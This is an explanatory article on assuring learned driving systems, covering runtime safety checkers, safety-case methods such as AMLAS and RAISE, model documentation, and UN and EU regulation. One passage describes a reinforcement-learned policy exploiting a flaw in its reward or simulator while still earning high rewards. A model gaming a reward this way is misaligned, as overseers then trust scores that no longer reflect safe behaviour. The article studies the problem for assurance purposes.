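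According to the same post, the World Decoder in Waymo's foundation model generates both the car's paths and "signals for trajectory validation". If the checking layer relies on those signals, an error in the shared perception could affect both the proposed path and the check. Waymo calls the layer separate but does not say in the post whether it has its own perception. An AI-based checker can handle situations that a short formula can't, but it needs the same kind of evidence as any other learned model.

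NVIDIA runs two complete driving stacks side by side, a safety-certified one for perception and planning and an end-to-end one that contains Alpamayo. According to 日経ビジネス電子版 Special, NVIDIA's Matt Cragun told a conference that an arbitration layer evaluates a path from each stack in real time and selects one. In an NVIDIA product brief (2025), safety guardrails and signals for anomalies and uncertainty feed into the choice between a validated end-to-end plan and a fallback plan. Choosing between two paths is harder than checking one with a safe stop as the backup, because both paths may be bad.

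The design is in production in the Mercedes-Benz CLA. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the classical stack provides redundancy in sensing, planning and execution. This should make the stack more independent than a checker that reads the model's own object list. The CLA's system is still driver assistance, so an attentive driver backs up both stacks, and its safety record won't show how well the arbitration works without the driver.

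Mobileye uses a primary system, a guardian and a fallback. The primary and the fallback each produce an answer, such as where the lane runs, and the guardian checks only whether the primary's answer is valid. If it isn't, the car uses the fallback's. Majority voting works for a yes-or-no question such as whether to brake, but it is unreliable for lane shapes because three systems can easily give three different ones. In slides on the design, Mobileye states that if each system fails with probability at most $\epsilon$, independently of the others, the combination fails with a probability of order $\epsilon^2$.

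The gain arises because at least two of the three systems must fail together. As with redundant sensors, a single cause such as low sun can defeat all three at once and wipe out most of the gain. Mobileye has tried to reduce such common causes at the level of the whole car. Its *Autonomous-Vehicle Safety Demands True Redundancy* (2020) describes developing two completely separate self-driving systems.

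Wayve builds its safety function into the learned system. Claims Journal's *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026), a Reuters report, says the driving engine produces a "safety map" of traffic as it develops and identifies safe paths. Tesla also moved to an end-to-end model a few years ago and relies on cameras alone, but the report describes no separate checker in its cars.

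### The dispute over end-to-end systems

Waymo told Reuters that end-to-end models "aren't enough to guarantee safety at scale". Mobileye complains that a model trained on human driving copies common mistakes, such as rolling through stop signs, and loses rare but correct behaviour. A check that the car has stopped would catch a rolling stop regardless of how the planner learned it.

The best argument for a separate layer is probably that some of the safety evidence can still be used after the model changes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that any change to the planning software restarts the count of test miles. A retrained model still needs testing, but a fixed rule about stopping distances stays the same, so the argument about rear-end collisions can stay largely as it was, as long as the rule's inputs and the fallback haven't changed either.

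Wayve's engineers argue that nobody can write rules for very unusual situations. Vijay Badrinarayanan, the company's vice president of AI, told Reuters that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in such situations, whereas human drivers stay safe by adapting cautiously. For example, a checker that never lets the car cross a solid line would leave it stuck behind a fallen tree, or overrule a model that had correctly understood a police officer's signal to cross.

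This is a good argument against a long rulebook but a much weaker one against a narrow physical check, because a car needs room to stop behind an overturned lorry just as it does behind a normal one. The two camps' approaches are also more alike than they sound, since Waymo's checker is learned and Wayve's system has an explicit map of safe paths. They still disagree about whether the check must be independent of the driving model.

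Crash data can't settle that yet. Waymo's record covers the model and the checker together, and each company is defending the product it sells. Siddartha Khastgir, a professor of safe autonomy at the University of Warwick, told Reuters that he wouldn't call either technology safer than the other. Nissan, which plans to put Wayve's system in a people carrier, calls the system the "most advanced" but finds its decisions hard to trace. Developers seem to be leaning towards a mixture. At the Japanese conference, Yuji Fujita of PwC Consulting said that combining rules for safety constraints with end-to-end AI for judging situations had become the mainstream approach.

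### Shared blind spots and dangerous stops

The 2018 crash in Tempe shows that a checker can do little when its information about the road is wrong. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, Uber's software placed the woman either standing still outside the car's lane or moving along the next one. Even a perfect following-distance check would have approved the car's path if it relied on the software's list of objects. When the software first placed her partly in the car's lane, the car was about 30 metres away and needed about 42 metres to stop. Volvo's emergency braking, which had its own sensors, avoided the collision in most of the later simulations, though these assumed that the sensors worked ideally.

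Too many rejections are also dangerous. *The Safety Shell* (2023), a review of ways to handle such insufficiencies, concludes that existing checks made while driving can't raise safety enough without seriously reducing the car's ability to continue its journey. A checker that raises too many false alarms may also end up disabled, as Uber's suppression of braking suggests.

Suppose a planner makes a dangerous proposal once in 10,000 hours, half of these proposals would injure someone, and a checker stops 90 per cent of them. The checker then prevents 4.5 injuries per 100,000 hours. Suppose it also wrongly rejects one plan in a million, which at ten plans a second is one every 28 hours, and the car responds by stopping in its lane on a motorway. If one such stop in 1,000 leads to an injury, the checker causes 3.6 injuries per 100,000 hours, which cancels most of the benefit. A fallback that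 can reach the hard shoulder before stopping might cut the risk of each stop to one in 10,000, and the checker would then cause only 0.36 injuries per 100,000 hours.

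## Building the safety argument for each kind of model

A proof about a small controller, a run of 30,000 encounters without a failure and a checker's error rates are all useful evidence, but none shows by itself that a car is safe enough to release. Someone has to connect each result to a claim about the car and justify that connection, which is harder for some kinds of model than for others.

### The parts of an argument

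In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define a claim as a statement that is true or false, and evidence as an artefact that establishes facts. The argument is the reasoning that links the two. Many safety engineers draw all this as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which also records the context of each claim and the strategy for splitting it into smaller ones. Part of the argument for the pedestrian example might look like this:

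| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | The detector finds a pedestrian too late in at most 5 of 100,000 encounters |
| Context | One software version, city streets, speeds up to 25 mph |
| Strategy | Argue separately for daylight, darkness and pedestrians hidden by parked vehicles |
| Evidence | Results of encounter tests in each condition |

The strategy can be wrong even when all the evidence is correct. For example, if the team tested only at noon and midnight, every smaller claim could look well supported even though the detector fails at dusk.

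A newer approach, Assurance 2.0, therefore adds "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false. A defeater here would be that the night tests include no children. The team has to refute it or openly accept the remaining risk. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), from the University of Warwick and Wayve, use this approach in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*. They note that engineers sometimes draw a GSN diagram only to document decisions they have already made. Looking for defeaters early makes that harder, because reviewers have to attack the argument while the design can still change.

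### The six stages of AMLAS

AMLAS is the University of York's method for building such an argument for a learned component. ISO/PAS 8800 has an example argument of its own in Annex B, but AMLAS is free to read and comes with a template for every stage. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) set it out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, mainly for supervised models that do not learn in use. The stages are:

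1. Scoping. The team takes the vehicle's safety requirements and decides which of them the learned component has to meet.
2. Requirements. The team turns these into measurable requirements on the model's performance and on its robustness to changes such as poor light.
3. Data. The team specifies what data it needs and collects separate sets for development, internal testing and final verification. It checks each set for relevance, completeness, accuracy and balance.
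4. Learning. The developers train and test candidate models, and log why they chose this type of model and these settings.
5. Verification. Other people test the chosen model on data that the developers have never seen, or prove properties of it.
6. Deployment. The team installs the model in the vehicle, tests the whole system, and shows that the system notices wrong outputs and responds safely.

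In stage 4, a developer has to justify using a supervised model at all, because the template includes a claim that the type of model suits the safety requirements. Unlike the developers, the people who collect the verification data in stage 3 aim to find realistic ways to make the model fail. They keep the data secret so that nobody can train the model to pass those particular cases.

AMLAS assumes that the vehicle's safety requirements are correct, which the safety case for the whole vehicle has to justify. It also includes a claim that the test platform represents the real one, but Hawkins and colleagues leave that claim undeveloped. This may be a small gap for a detector tested on recorded images from the same cameras, but the claim is a large part of the argument for a policy that has only driven in a simulator.

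In one of their deployment examples, a pedestrian detector is right in 80 per cent of images, and the system compensates by taking the majority result over several consecutive images. This helps little if the detector repeats its mistakes from one image to the next, so the safety argument also needs evidence about how errors cluster.

### SMIRK, a complete case for a supervised detector

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents the full AMLAS argument for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that exists only in a simulator. SMIRK assists a driver on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic. Even so, the argument needed 34 documents, datasets and other artefacts.

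When the radar finds an object less than four seconds from a collision, a YOLOv5 network with about 7.5 million parameters looks for a pedestrian in the camera image. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly detector, compresses that part of the image and tries to reconstruct it. A poor reconstruction suggests that the object doesn't resemble the training data, so SMIRK leaves the braking to the driver. This should stop the car from braking for objects such as traffic cones.

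The simulator offered eight human figures. The team put each one through the same 616 scenarios, varying its speed, direction and distance. Three figures went into the development data, two into the internal tests and three into the verification data: a businesswoman, a child and a construction worker. Engineers from a different company carried out the verification, with these results:

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
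|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections per image, within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Missed pedestrians per image, within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False alarms per image, within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Runs of five images with two or more misses, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The detector also placed every pedestrian to within 13 centimetres, against a limit of 50, and was fast enough to process ten images a second. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements, but their published data don't support two of the results.

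The fourth requirement allows 1 per cent of five-image runs to contain more than one miss. The limit used in the results is 3 per cent, so the complete system passes at 2.3 per cent, but it would fail the requirement as written.

The other problem is that SMIRK missed the construction worker too often. His miss rate within 50 metres comes to between 8 and 9 per cent, which is over the 7 per cent limit, but the average is within the limit because SMIRK rarely missed the other two figures. The detector alone raised too many false alarms. Adding the anomaly detector fixed that but increased the number of misses within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, and the worker accounts for about 92 per cent of the increase. There was no construction worker in the training data, so the anomaly detector probably classed him as an anomaly. Borg and colleagues did check the limits separately for the child, whom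 they considered the most difficult case, and those results passed.

SMIRK also keeps rejecting an object once it has classed it as an anomaly, whatever later images show. The team could justify this in a simulated world with only one object at a time, but one wrong rejection makes SMIRK miss the object for the rest of the encounter.

In tests of the whole system, SMIRK started braking immediately in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, including four with the construction worker, and avoided 23 of the collisions. In one of the other two, the car was still moving at almost its full speed of 16 metres a second when it hit a pedestrian running towards it. The test still counted as a pass because the criterion required SMIRK only to start braking. Even if the scenarios had been a random sample, 25 passes would only rule out a failure rate above about 11 per cent.

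The numerical limits are also weakly justified. The team took the 93 per cent figure from an example in the AMLAS guidance and then checked in simulation that it was workable, but did not derive it from a tolerable rate of injuries. A 7 per cent miss rate might be acceptable in a car with an attentive driver, which is the case SMIRK addresses, but that argument would not transfer to a robotaxi.

Borg and colleagues report other limits. The simulated scenes vary so little that the model saw few objects other than pedestrians, and the false-alarm tests used cubes, cones and similar shapes. Every pedestrian had the same radar signature. The safety argument does not cover deliberate attacks. The companies involved were so worried about liability that the team removed most of the record of who had done what. The team also warns that nobody should use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

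SMIRK is still a useful example. Outsiders can find the problem with the construction worker only because the team published its results for each group of pedestrians. They can rarely check commercial safety cases this way.

### AMLAS-RL, where plans replace datasets

A policy trained by reinforcement learning (RL) has no fixed training set to inspect, because it produces its own data by acting. Imrie and colleagues, also at York, adapted the method for such policies as AMLAS-RL. In stage 3, three plans replace the three datasets. The training plan specifies the simulator, how each run starts and ends, and what the developers record. The internal test plan sets out how they will evaluate the policy. A separate team writes the verification plan and keeps it from the developers.

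The four data checks still apply, but to the simulator and the plans. Accuracy means that the simulated vehicle moves like the real one, and relevance means that the simulated sensor data match what the deployed system will receive. The simulator also has to cover the whole operating environment, and training has to repeat important situations often enough.

Requirements also differ between kinds of model. For a detector, developers translate the vehicle's requirements into numerical requirements on bounding boxes. A policy in full control of the vehicle needs no such translation, because its actions are the vehicle's actions. In Imrie and colleagues' example, the policy's requirements are identical to the vehicle's.

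The example is a small simulated delivery vehicle that has to reach a goal within 250 time steps, before its energy runs out. It must avoid one obstacle and should stay out of several unsafe zones, which could damage its cargo. The positions change on every run. The developers trained a policy for 500 runs and tested it on 1,000 more. The verification team then ran 500 ordinary trials and 250 that started close to the obstacle.

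| Requirement | Limit | Internal test | Ordinary verification | Starting near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in time | At least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | 20 | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 |
| Hits the obstacle | At most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle passed the ordinary tests but failed two of the three requirements when it started near the obstacle. Imrie and colleagues therefore advise returning to stage 3 and do not claim that the vehicle is ready. This supports the method because the targeted trials revealed a weakness that averaging over random trials had hidden.

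The passes are less convincing than they look. A result of 60.2 per cent in 1,000 trials has a 95 per cent interval of about 57 to 63 per cent, so it doesn't establish that the true rate is at least 60 per cent. A policy with a true success rate of 59 per cent would have about a 27 per cent chance of passing the same test. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate exceeds 60 per cent, the developers would need about 626 successes in 1,000 trials. The failure near the obstacle is also uncertain, because 57.6 per cent in 250 trials is compatible with a true rate anywhere from 51 to 64 per cent.

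Each mission may spend at most 20 steps in unsafe zones, but the test results include only the average over missions. If half the missions spent 2 steps in a zone and the other half spent 30, the average would be 16, yet half the missions would break the limit. The test report should give the share of missions above 20 steps.

The verification team also built a simplified mathematical model of the vehicle's behaviour and analysed it with a model checker. The analysis gave a success rate of 60.4 per cent, close to the test results. This formal analysis provides only limited confirmation of those results, because the team estimated the model's probabilities from 5,000 more runs of the same policy in the same simulator.

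### Errors in the printed equations

The equations in the AMLAS-RL paper are a useful exercise for a reviewer. The reward at each step is the vehicle's progress $r_t$ minus a cost $c_t$:

$$R_t = r_t - c_t, \qquad c_t = \begin{cases} -0.1 & \text{in an unsafe zone} \\ -10 & \text{in a collision} \end{cases}$$

Subtracting −10 adds 10, so a policy trained on this formula would earn a bonus for every collision. The costs should be positive.

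The conditions for the model checker also appear to be reversed. The paper numbers a collision as state 2 and reaching the goal as state 3, but it requires a probability of at least 0.6 for state 2 and at most 0.1 for state 3. As written, these conditions require the vehicle to crash on at least 60 per cent of its missions and reach the goal on no more than 10 per cent.

The software was probably right and the mistakes are only in the paper, because a vehicle rewarded for crashing would be unlikely to reach its goal so often in the tests. But an assessor can't rely on that inference, so someone has to compare the formulas with the code that ran. A person who wrote neither is more likely to notice a wrong sign.

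The printed collision rate of 7.56 per cent needs an explanation too. It can't be the result of the test that the paper describes, because it would mean 75.6 collisions in 1,000 trials. The figure may come from a different number of trials or be a typing error. In a real safety case, every such number should be traceable to a stored test log.

### RAISE, an argument about instructions

Yu and colleagues built a partial safety case for SimLingo, the small vision-language-action model (VLA) that drives in simulation and accepts written commands. Their method, RAISE, starts with a conventional hazard analysis. They list the system's functions, such as reaching its destination or rejecting dangerous instructions, and pair each with nine driving situations, including intersections, lane changes, overtaking and reversing. For each pair, they ask what would happen if the function failed, and rate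 the risk.

They then add a list of "safe events", which ordinary hazard analysis leaves out. These events describe what should happen when the car follows a harmless instruction, and they have no risk rating.

The two lists lead to two reusable argument patterns, one for the claim that the system rejects dangerous instructions and one for the claim that it accepts safe ones. Each pattern splits its claim by driving situation, and the safety engineer fills in the details for a particular vehicle. For SimLingo, one branch would claim that the car refuses a dangerous instruction at an intersection. RAISE keeps splitting claims until evidence in the system's documentation could support each one.

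The argument has little evidence for that last step. SimLingo's published tests measure how often it follows instructions with its refusals switched off, not how often it refuses dangerous instructions. RAISE shows which figures an assessor should ask for, but many of them don't exist yet.

The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use. Its context states that SimLingo drives in the CARLA simulator, with a camera as its sensor, among vehicles and pedestrians that behave randomly. Within that context the claim is legitimate, but it says nothing about a car on the road. To extend it, a developer would need separate evidence that:

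- the model copes with glare, dirt and other faults in real camera images
- the real car brakes and steers as the simulated one does
- the car is safe among people who react to it, which random movement doesn't test
- the tests cover the ways in which passengers phrase requests, including words that a speech recogniser gets wrong

Yu and colleagues leave it to future work to handle ambiguous or malicious language, conflicts between the model's inputs, and uncertainty. These are probably among the hardest parts of the safety argument for a product that takes spoken commands from strangers.

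### The weakest step for each kind of model

A supervised model's safety argument is most likely to fail at the claim that the data cover everything the model will encounter. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a sign classifier that must handle 43 kinds of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight levels of obstruction. That makes 16,856 combinations, counting only the factors somebody thought of. Adding more data doesn't necessarily improve coverage. SMIRK's verification data contained over 200,000 images, but they showed only three figures, and another 200,000 images of those three would have revealed little about anyone else. The best remedy is to compare the test set with independent records of who and what uses the road, and to report results for each group separately.

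The safety argument for a reinforcement-learned policy is weakest where it claims that a high reward in the simulator means safe driving on the road. The policy may have learned to exploit a flaw in the reward or the simulator, in which case it would keep earning high rewards in further runs of the same simulator. A reviewer can read the whole reward function, unlike a training set of a million images, but the simulator is harder to check. Testing the policy in a second simulator helps, and comparing simulated runs with matched runs in a real vehicle helps more.

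A generative model that accepts free text has no complete list of inputs to test, and often no single right output to compare with. Lee and colleagues add that developers discover much of what such a model can do only after training it, so the hazard analysis may be out of date by the time testing ends. They also note that without a single right answer, developers often argue by comparison, for instance that the model is no worse than the system it replaces. This argument is weaker than showing that the model meets a fixed limit, especially if nobody showed that the old system was safe.

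A developer can reduce this problem by limiting what passengers can ask for. If they can choose only from 20 fixed requests, such as "stop at the next safe place", testers can try each one in thousands of scenes. This restricts the language input, though the camera images remain open-ended. The developer gives up some of the flexibility that made a VLA attractive, but can complete the safety argument.

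Many current planners combine supervised learning, reinforcement learning and generation, and have the weaknesses of all three. *Alpamayo-R1* was trained first on recorded driving and then with rewards, and it produces its paths by sampling. Its safety case would have to show that the recordings cover enough driving situations, that the reward is appropriate, and that the range of possible paths is acceptable. It would also have to show that reinforcement learning did not undo what the model learned from the recordings.

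### What an end-to-end system takes away

In a car with separate modules, the argument can follow the chain from the sensors to the brakes:

$$P(\text{dangerous miss}) \;\le\; P(\text{not detected}) + P(\text{unsafe plan} \mid \text{detected}) + P(\text{late braking} \mid \text{safe plan})$$

A team that allows a failure probability of $10^{-4}$ per encounter might assign $5 \times 10^{-5}$ to detection, $4 \times 10^{-5}$ to planning and $10^{-5}$ to braking. It can then test the detector on recorded encounters, the planner in a simulator that supplies correct object positions, and the brakes on a track. If it later replaces the planner, it can keep most of the evidence for the detector and the brakes.

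A network that maps images directly to a path has no separate detection output, so the first two terms merge into one. The developer has to show that the whole chain from camera to path is safe, and show it again after each retraining.

End-to-end driving models often still expose some intermediate outputs. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes connecting a safety layer that can read these outputs to TransFuser++, an end-to-end model not designed for modular use. Such outputs support a claim about the plan only if the plan depends on them, which a developer can test by editing the input images. The developer can also make a separate claim about an independent runtime checker, but only for the hazards it covers.

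Another option is to organise the argument around the development process, as Chen and colleagues do for end-to-end driving. They divide the work into requirements, testing and the period after release, and examine each phase under six headings borrowed from manufacturing quality control: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. This is a good way to find forgotten topics, such as who trained the annotators. Such an argument can show that the developers worked carefully, but it can't establish a maximum failure rate for the car. Chen and colleagues also note that developers of end-to-end systems can't rely on standards alone, because none have been validated for the technology yet. Guan and colleagues find that most public evidence for the safety of end-to-end systems consists of benchmark results, with few formal guarantees.

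Modular arguments can also make a system seem safer than it is. In the 2018 crash in Tempe, a claim that Uber's system would detect the pedestrian in time would have been true, but the system failed at the connection between detection and prediction. A modular argument needs a claim about every such connection, so the team has to think of each one, whereas a test of the whole system exercises even the connections nobody thought of.

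## Documenting the model, its updates and its failures in service

A safety argument applies to one version of a model, and developers keep releasing new versions. If a car injures someone two years after the model's release, an investigator needs to know which version was driving, how its developers trained it and why they chose it over the alternatives. The developers have to record this when they make the decision, because memory and surviving files rarely give a full account later.

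### What to record

Some items belong in the record of every model:

- the driving function, the operational design domain (ODD) and the safety requirement, with its derivation
- the exact parameters, code and onboard computer
- the sources of the training and test data, and how the team selected them
- the alternatives the team rejected, with their test results
- all test results, including failed attempts and separate results for each group of road users
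- known weaknesses, and who accepted them
- the versions of the other components that the model depends on

Since one model name can cover several versions, developers can also record a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the whole parameter file. Changing a single parameter changes the hash, so an investigator can check whether the car was running the file the testers approved.

Each kind of model adds its own items:

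| Kind of model | Additional items | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Labelling instructions, measured label errors, number of examples for each class and condition | Whether a group the model misses was rare or mislabelled in the data |
| Imitation-trained | Whose driving, where, and which drives the team removed | Whether the model copied a habit |
| Reinforcement-learned | Full reward with weights and discount factor, simulator version, simulated drivers, conditions for ending a run, stopping rule | Whether the reward or the simulator favoured the behaviour |
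| Generative | Origin of the base model, sampling settings, seeds, text limit, compression | Whether the car samples from the distribution that the testers examined |

The stopping rule determines when reinforcement learning (RL) ends and which saved copy of the policy the team keeps. It matters because a policy can get worse during training. Suppose a team saves 20 copies, each with a true success rate of 60 per cent, and tests each in 250 runs. The highest score will be about 66 per cent on average, purely by luck. The record should therefore state how many copies the team compared, and the chosen copy needs a fresh test.

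A planner built on another company's base model can inherit weaknesses from training data the carmaker has never seen. If the supplier won't disclose that data, the record should list this as a gap.

Here is a short sample entry for an invented planner:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Function and ODD | Planner 4.2; city streets up to 25 mph, dry roads, day and night |
| Requirement | At most 4 dangerous outcomes caused by the planner per 100,000 pedestrian encounters |
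| Model | Diffusion planner, trained on 40,000 hours of human driving, then by RL |
| Rejected: same planner without RL | 11 dangerous outcomes in 75,000 simulated encounters |
| Rejected: rule-based planner | No dangerous outcomes, but stuck behind parked vans on 6% of routes |
| Reward and simulator | Reward file 12, simulator 8.3; a run ends at a collision or after 20 seconds |
| Stopping rule | 300 million steps, fixed in advance; best of 3 training runs on development scenes |
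| Base model | Open image network, version 2.1; training data undisclosed |
| Settings in the car | 10 denoising steps, 8-bit parameters, seed logged for every plan |
| Result | No dangerous outcomes in 75,000 new simulated encounters, first attempt |
| Known weakness | Only 40 of these encounters involved a wheelchair user |
| Retest after | Any change to the items above or to the detector |

An outsider can use this entry to challenge the decision. The rule-based planner passed the same safety test, but the team rejected it because it got stuck. That may be a good reason, since a stranded car can also be dangerous, but the team should have to defend it. The 40 encounters with wheelchair users only rule out a failure rate above about 7 per cent for that group. The result also depends on how well simulator 8.3 matches the road, so the full record would include evidence of that match.

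### What the two UN instruments require

The UN's vehicle forum adopted Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation (GTR) No. 26 in June 2026. Both cover systems that perform the entire driving task within their ODD, at level 3 and above. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the two differ in legal effect. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, such as EU members and Japan, which recognise each other's approvals. A GTR is a template for a wider group that includes the US and China, and each country decides how to put it into national law.

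Regulation No. 185 isn't in force yet. Countries can object until the end of January 2027, and according to the United Nations, a country can also accept the regulation but give notice that it won't apply it from that date.

Manufacturers have three main duties under both texts. They must have a safety management system, meaning procedures for finding and controlling risks. UN News (2026) reports that it must cover the driving system's whole life and be audited. They must also have a safety case for the driving system, and must monitor its performance on the road and report safety problems. Vehicles must also carry a recorder for safety-relevant data, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

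The safety case has to show that the system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organisation, argues that this standard is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it, and that a safety case without independent review could become a paperwork exercise. That risk is greater in the US, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, than under Regulation No. 185, which requires an approval authority to review the case before the manufacturer can sell the vehicle.

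Even so, the authority may not always know how to check a requirement. A British paper of September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, identifies requirements in the regulation with no specific assessment provision, and assessment provisions with no matching requirement.

Neither instrument appears to set different requirements for supervised, reinforcement-learned and generative models. The notice from the US regulator NHTSA, *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), lists six groups of provisions in the draft GTR, none specific to AI. The draft did contain a statement on the use of AI, and in December 2025 OICA and CLEPA, the trade bodies for carmakers and suppliers, submitted a clarification of it. GlobalAutoRegs lists the draft GTR as the clarification's related document. A developer of a generative planner therefore has to meet the same outcome as other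 developers and work out what evidence would show that it has.

China has gone further with its own mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, for level 3 and level 4 systems. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In the US, NHTSA is collecting comments until July 2027 on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and data reporting.

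### Reporting from the road

The draft GTR requires manufacturers to notify authorities promptly of critical occurrences, send short-term reports on significant ones, and report broader trends periodically. The US already requires crash reports. Under changes described in a Federal Register notice, reports of the most severe crashes are due within five days and reports of less severe ones monthly.

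Crash reports alone can't show whether a fleet is getting safer. Consumer Reports wants companies to include the miles driven with the system engaged, since ten crashes in a million miles is a hundred times the rate of ten in a hundred million. It also wants them to report whether the car had left its ODD and whether a remote assistant was involved. None of these items identifies the model. Adding the software version and its hash would let an investigator connect a crash to the developer's record.

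Near misses can give an earlier warning. A European Commission paper from October 2026 tested near-miss indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from a large driving study. The distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with a score of 0.883, which means it ranks a random crash as more dangerous than a random normal drive about 88 per cent of the time. Chance would give 50 per cent. But the data came from human drivers, and a robotaxi that keeps generous gaps may fail in ways that this distance doesn't reveal.

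Monitoring is less developed than the rules suggest. Connected Automated Driving's *After-deployment continuous assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes the assessment of automated vehicles in use as "conceptual, not yet operational".

### Driver assistance and the EU AI Act

Driver assistance falls outside both UN instruments and is covered by UN Regulation No. 171, whose rules fit end-to-end networks poorly. Gouweleeuw and Mostert (2026), speaking for RDW, the Dutch approval authority, give two reasons in *ADAS L2 developments*: engineers sometimes can't keep such a network within the regulation's specific limits, and the usual tests assume that a system's behaviour is repeatable.

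Article 39 of the EU type-approval regulation allows exemptions for new technology that can't meet existing rules. The manufacturer must identify those rules and prove with test results that the technology is at least as safe as they require. The authority then checks the evidence in simulation, on a track and on public roads. The first approval covers only a specific territory, and the authority and manufacturer must assess whether each software update affects the exemptions. This route is demanding, but it produces evidence about the particular network, unlike a general statement that the rules are technology-neutral.

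The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts vehicles under EU type-approval law from nearly all of its duties for high-risk AI (Article 2(2)). In many other products, an AI safety component counts as high-risk, and its maker has duties on risk management, data quality, documentation, logging and human oversight. For vehicles, Articles 107 and 109 instead require the Commission to take the same requirements into account when it writes future rules on AI safety components. These requirements could appear in rules such as the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles.

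A carmaker therefore shows an approval authority that its pedestrian detector is safe under vehicle law, without a separate AI Act assessment. The Act still requires companies that supply general-purpose models in the EU to give developers who build on them information about the models' capabilities and limits. Most openly licensed models are exempt from that duty, so a carmaker that builds a vision-language-action model on one may have to rely on what the base model's developer chose to publish.

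### Three proposals still under discussion

The UN set up a working group on AI because approval authorities had no frame of reference for auditing how companies develop AI systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The group is writing a reference document on how AI is used in vehicle safety systems, the risks and ways to manage them. It missed its first deadline, and GlobalAutoRegs' *AI informal group status report to WP.29* (2026) records its request for an extension until June 2027.

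A draft from May 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, covers risks from initial specification through use on the road, including insufficient documentation, opaque models, poor test coverage and changes in traffic after release. Canada proposed additions on regression, in which an update breaks something that used to work. Britain proposed adding ineffective change management and a lack of independence between developers and testers. Germany and Japan want recommended requirements on datasets, test thresholds and repeated evaluation, while the American carmakers' association wants neutral statements that don't anticipate regulation. The document's practical value will depend largely on how this dispute is settled, because an authority can hold a manufacturer to a threshold more easily than to a description of good practice.

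Japan submitted a separate paper on end-to-end driving in October 2026. Japan accepts that such systems can respond flexibly and need less detailed maps, but is concerned that their behaviour may be hard to reproduce and the root cause of a crash hard to find. It proposes identifying the problems first, then discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the rules.

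Reproducing a plan requires the same parameters, software, random numbers and input. The random numbers need little storage. *Alpamayo-R1* uses 128 for each path, or about 5 kilobytes a second at ten paths a second, and a seed takes even less space. Camera images need far more, about 435 megabytes a second before compression for seven full-HD cameras at ten images a second. Ordinary video compression changes the pixels slightly, so the same network may choose a different path when an investigator replays the recording. A rule on reproducibility would therefore need to specify how much exact footage from before a crash the car must keep, or how close a replayed path must be to the original.

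Replaying a plan doesn't show why the network produced it. To find out whether the network missed a pedestrian or planned badly, an investigator would still have to edit the input images and check whether the planned path changes.

The Netherlands proposed an AI management system in the same month. Manufacturers would have organisational procedures for data, model development, testing, changes and monitoring, much as they already do for cybersecurity. The Netherlands argues that this would avoid the need for product-specific AI tests and for a new approval after each model update.

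That last benefit is the most contentious. Guidance that the UN forum adopted in 2024, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *Considerations on Artificial Intelligence in the context of road vehicles* (2024), recommends that AI updates not significantly change certified functions unless certification resumes. A fair argument for the Dutch approach is that approving every small update separately could delay safety fixes. But an audit of procedures can't show that an updated model still stops for school buses. A workable compromise would let manufacturers release updates without a new approval only if the updates pass a fixed set of regression tests that the authority has agreed in advance.

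### Why retraining breaks old behaviour

A network uses the same parameters for many different scenes, so correcting one mistake can create another. Take the last step of a toy detector, which multiplies two features by two weights and adds the results. It reports a pedestrian if the score is above zero:

$$s = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

With both weights at 1, the detector finds pedestrian A but misses pedestrian B. To correct this, training adds half of B's features to the weights:

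| Pedestrian | Features | Score with weights (1, 1) | Score after the correction, (0.5, 1.4) | Score with weights (1, 1.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | 1.0 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| B | (−1, 0.8) | −0.2 | 0.62 | 0.2 |

The detector now finds B and misses A. The last column gives weights that detect both, but nothing in training on B alone favours them. Developers reduce this problem, often called catastrophic forgetting, by keeping old examples in the training data. Real networks have millions of parameters and more capacity to fit both cases, but also far more old behaviour to preserve.

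Retraining can also cause problems other than forgetting. A detector's confidence scores may shift, so the old threshold gives a different miss rate. A policy retrained by RL with a new reward weight may enter situations the old one avoided. Even an improved detector can make the car perform worse if the planner had adapted to the old detector's errors. For example, a new detector might find pedestrians sooner but estimate their positions less consistently, causing the planner to brake for people on the pavement.

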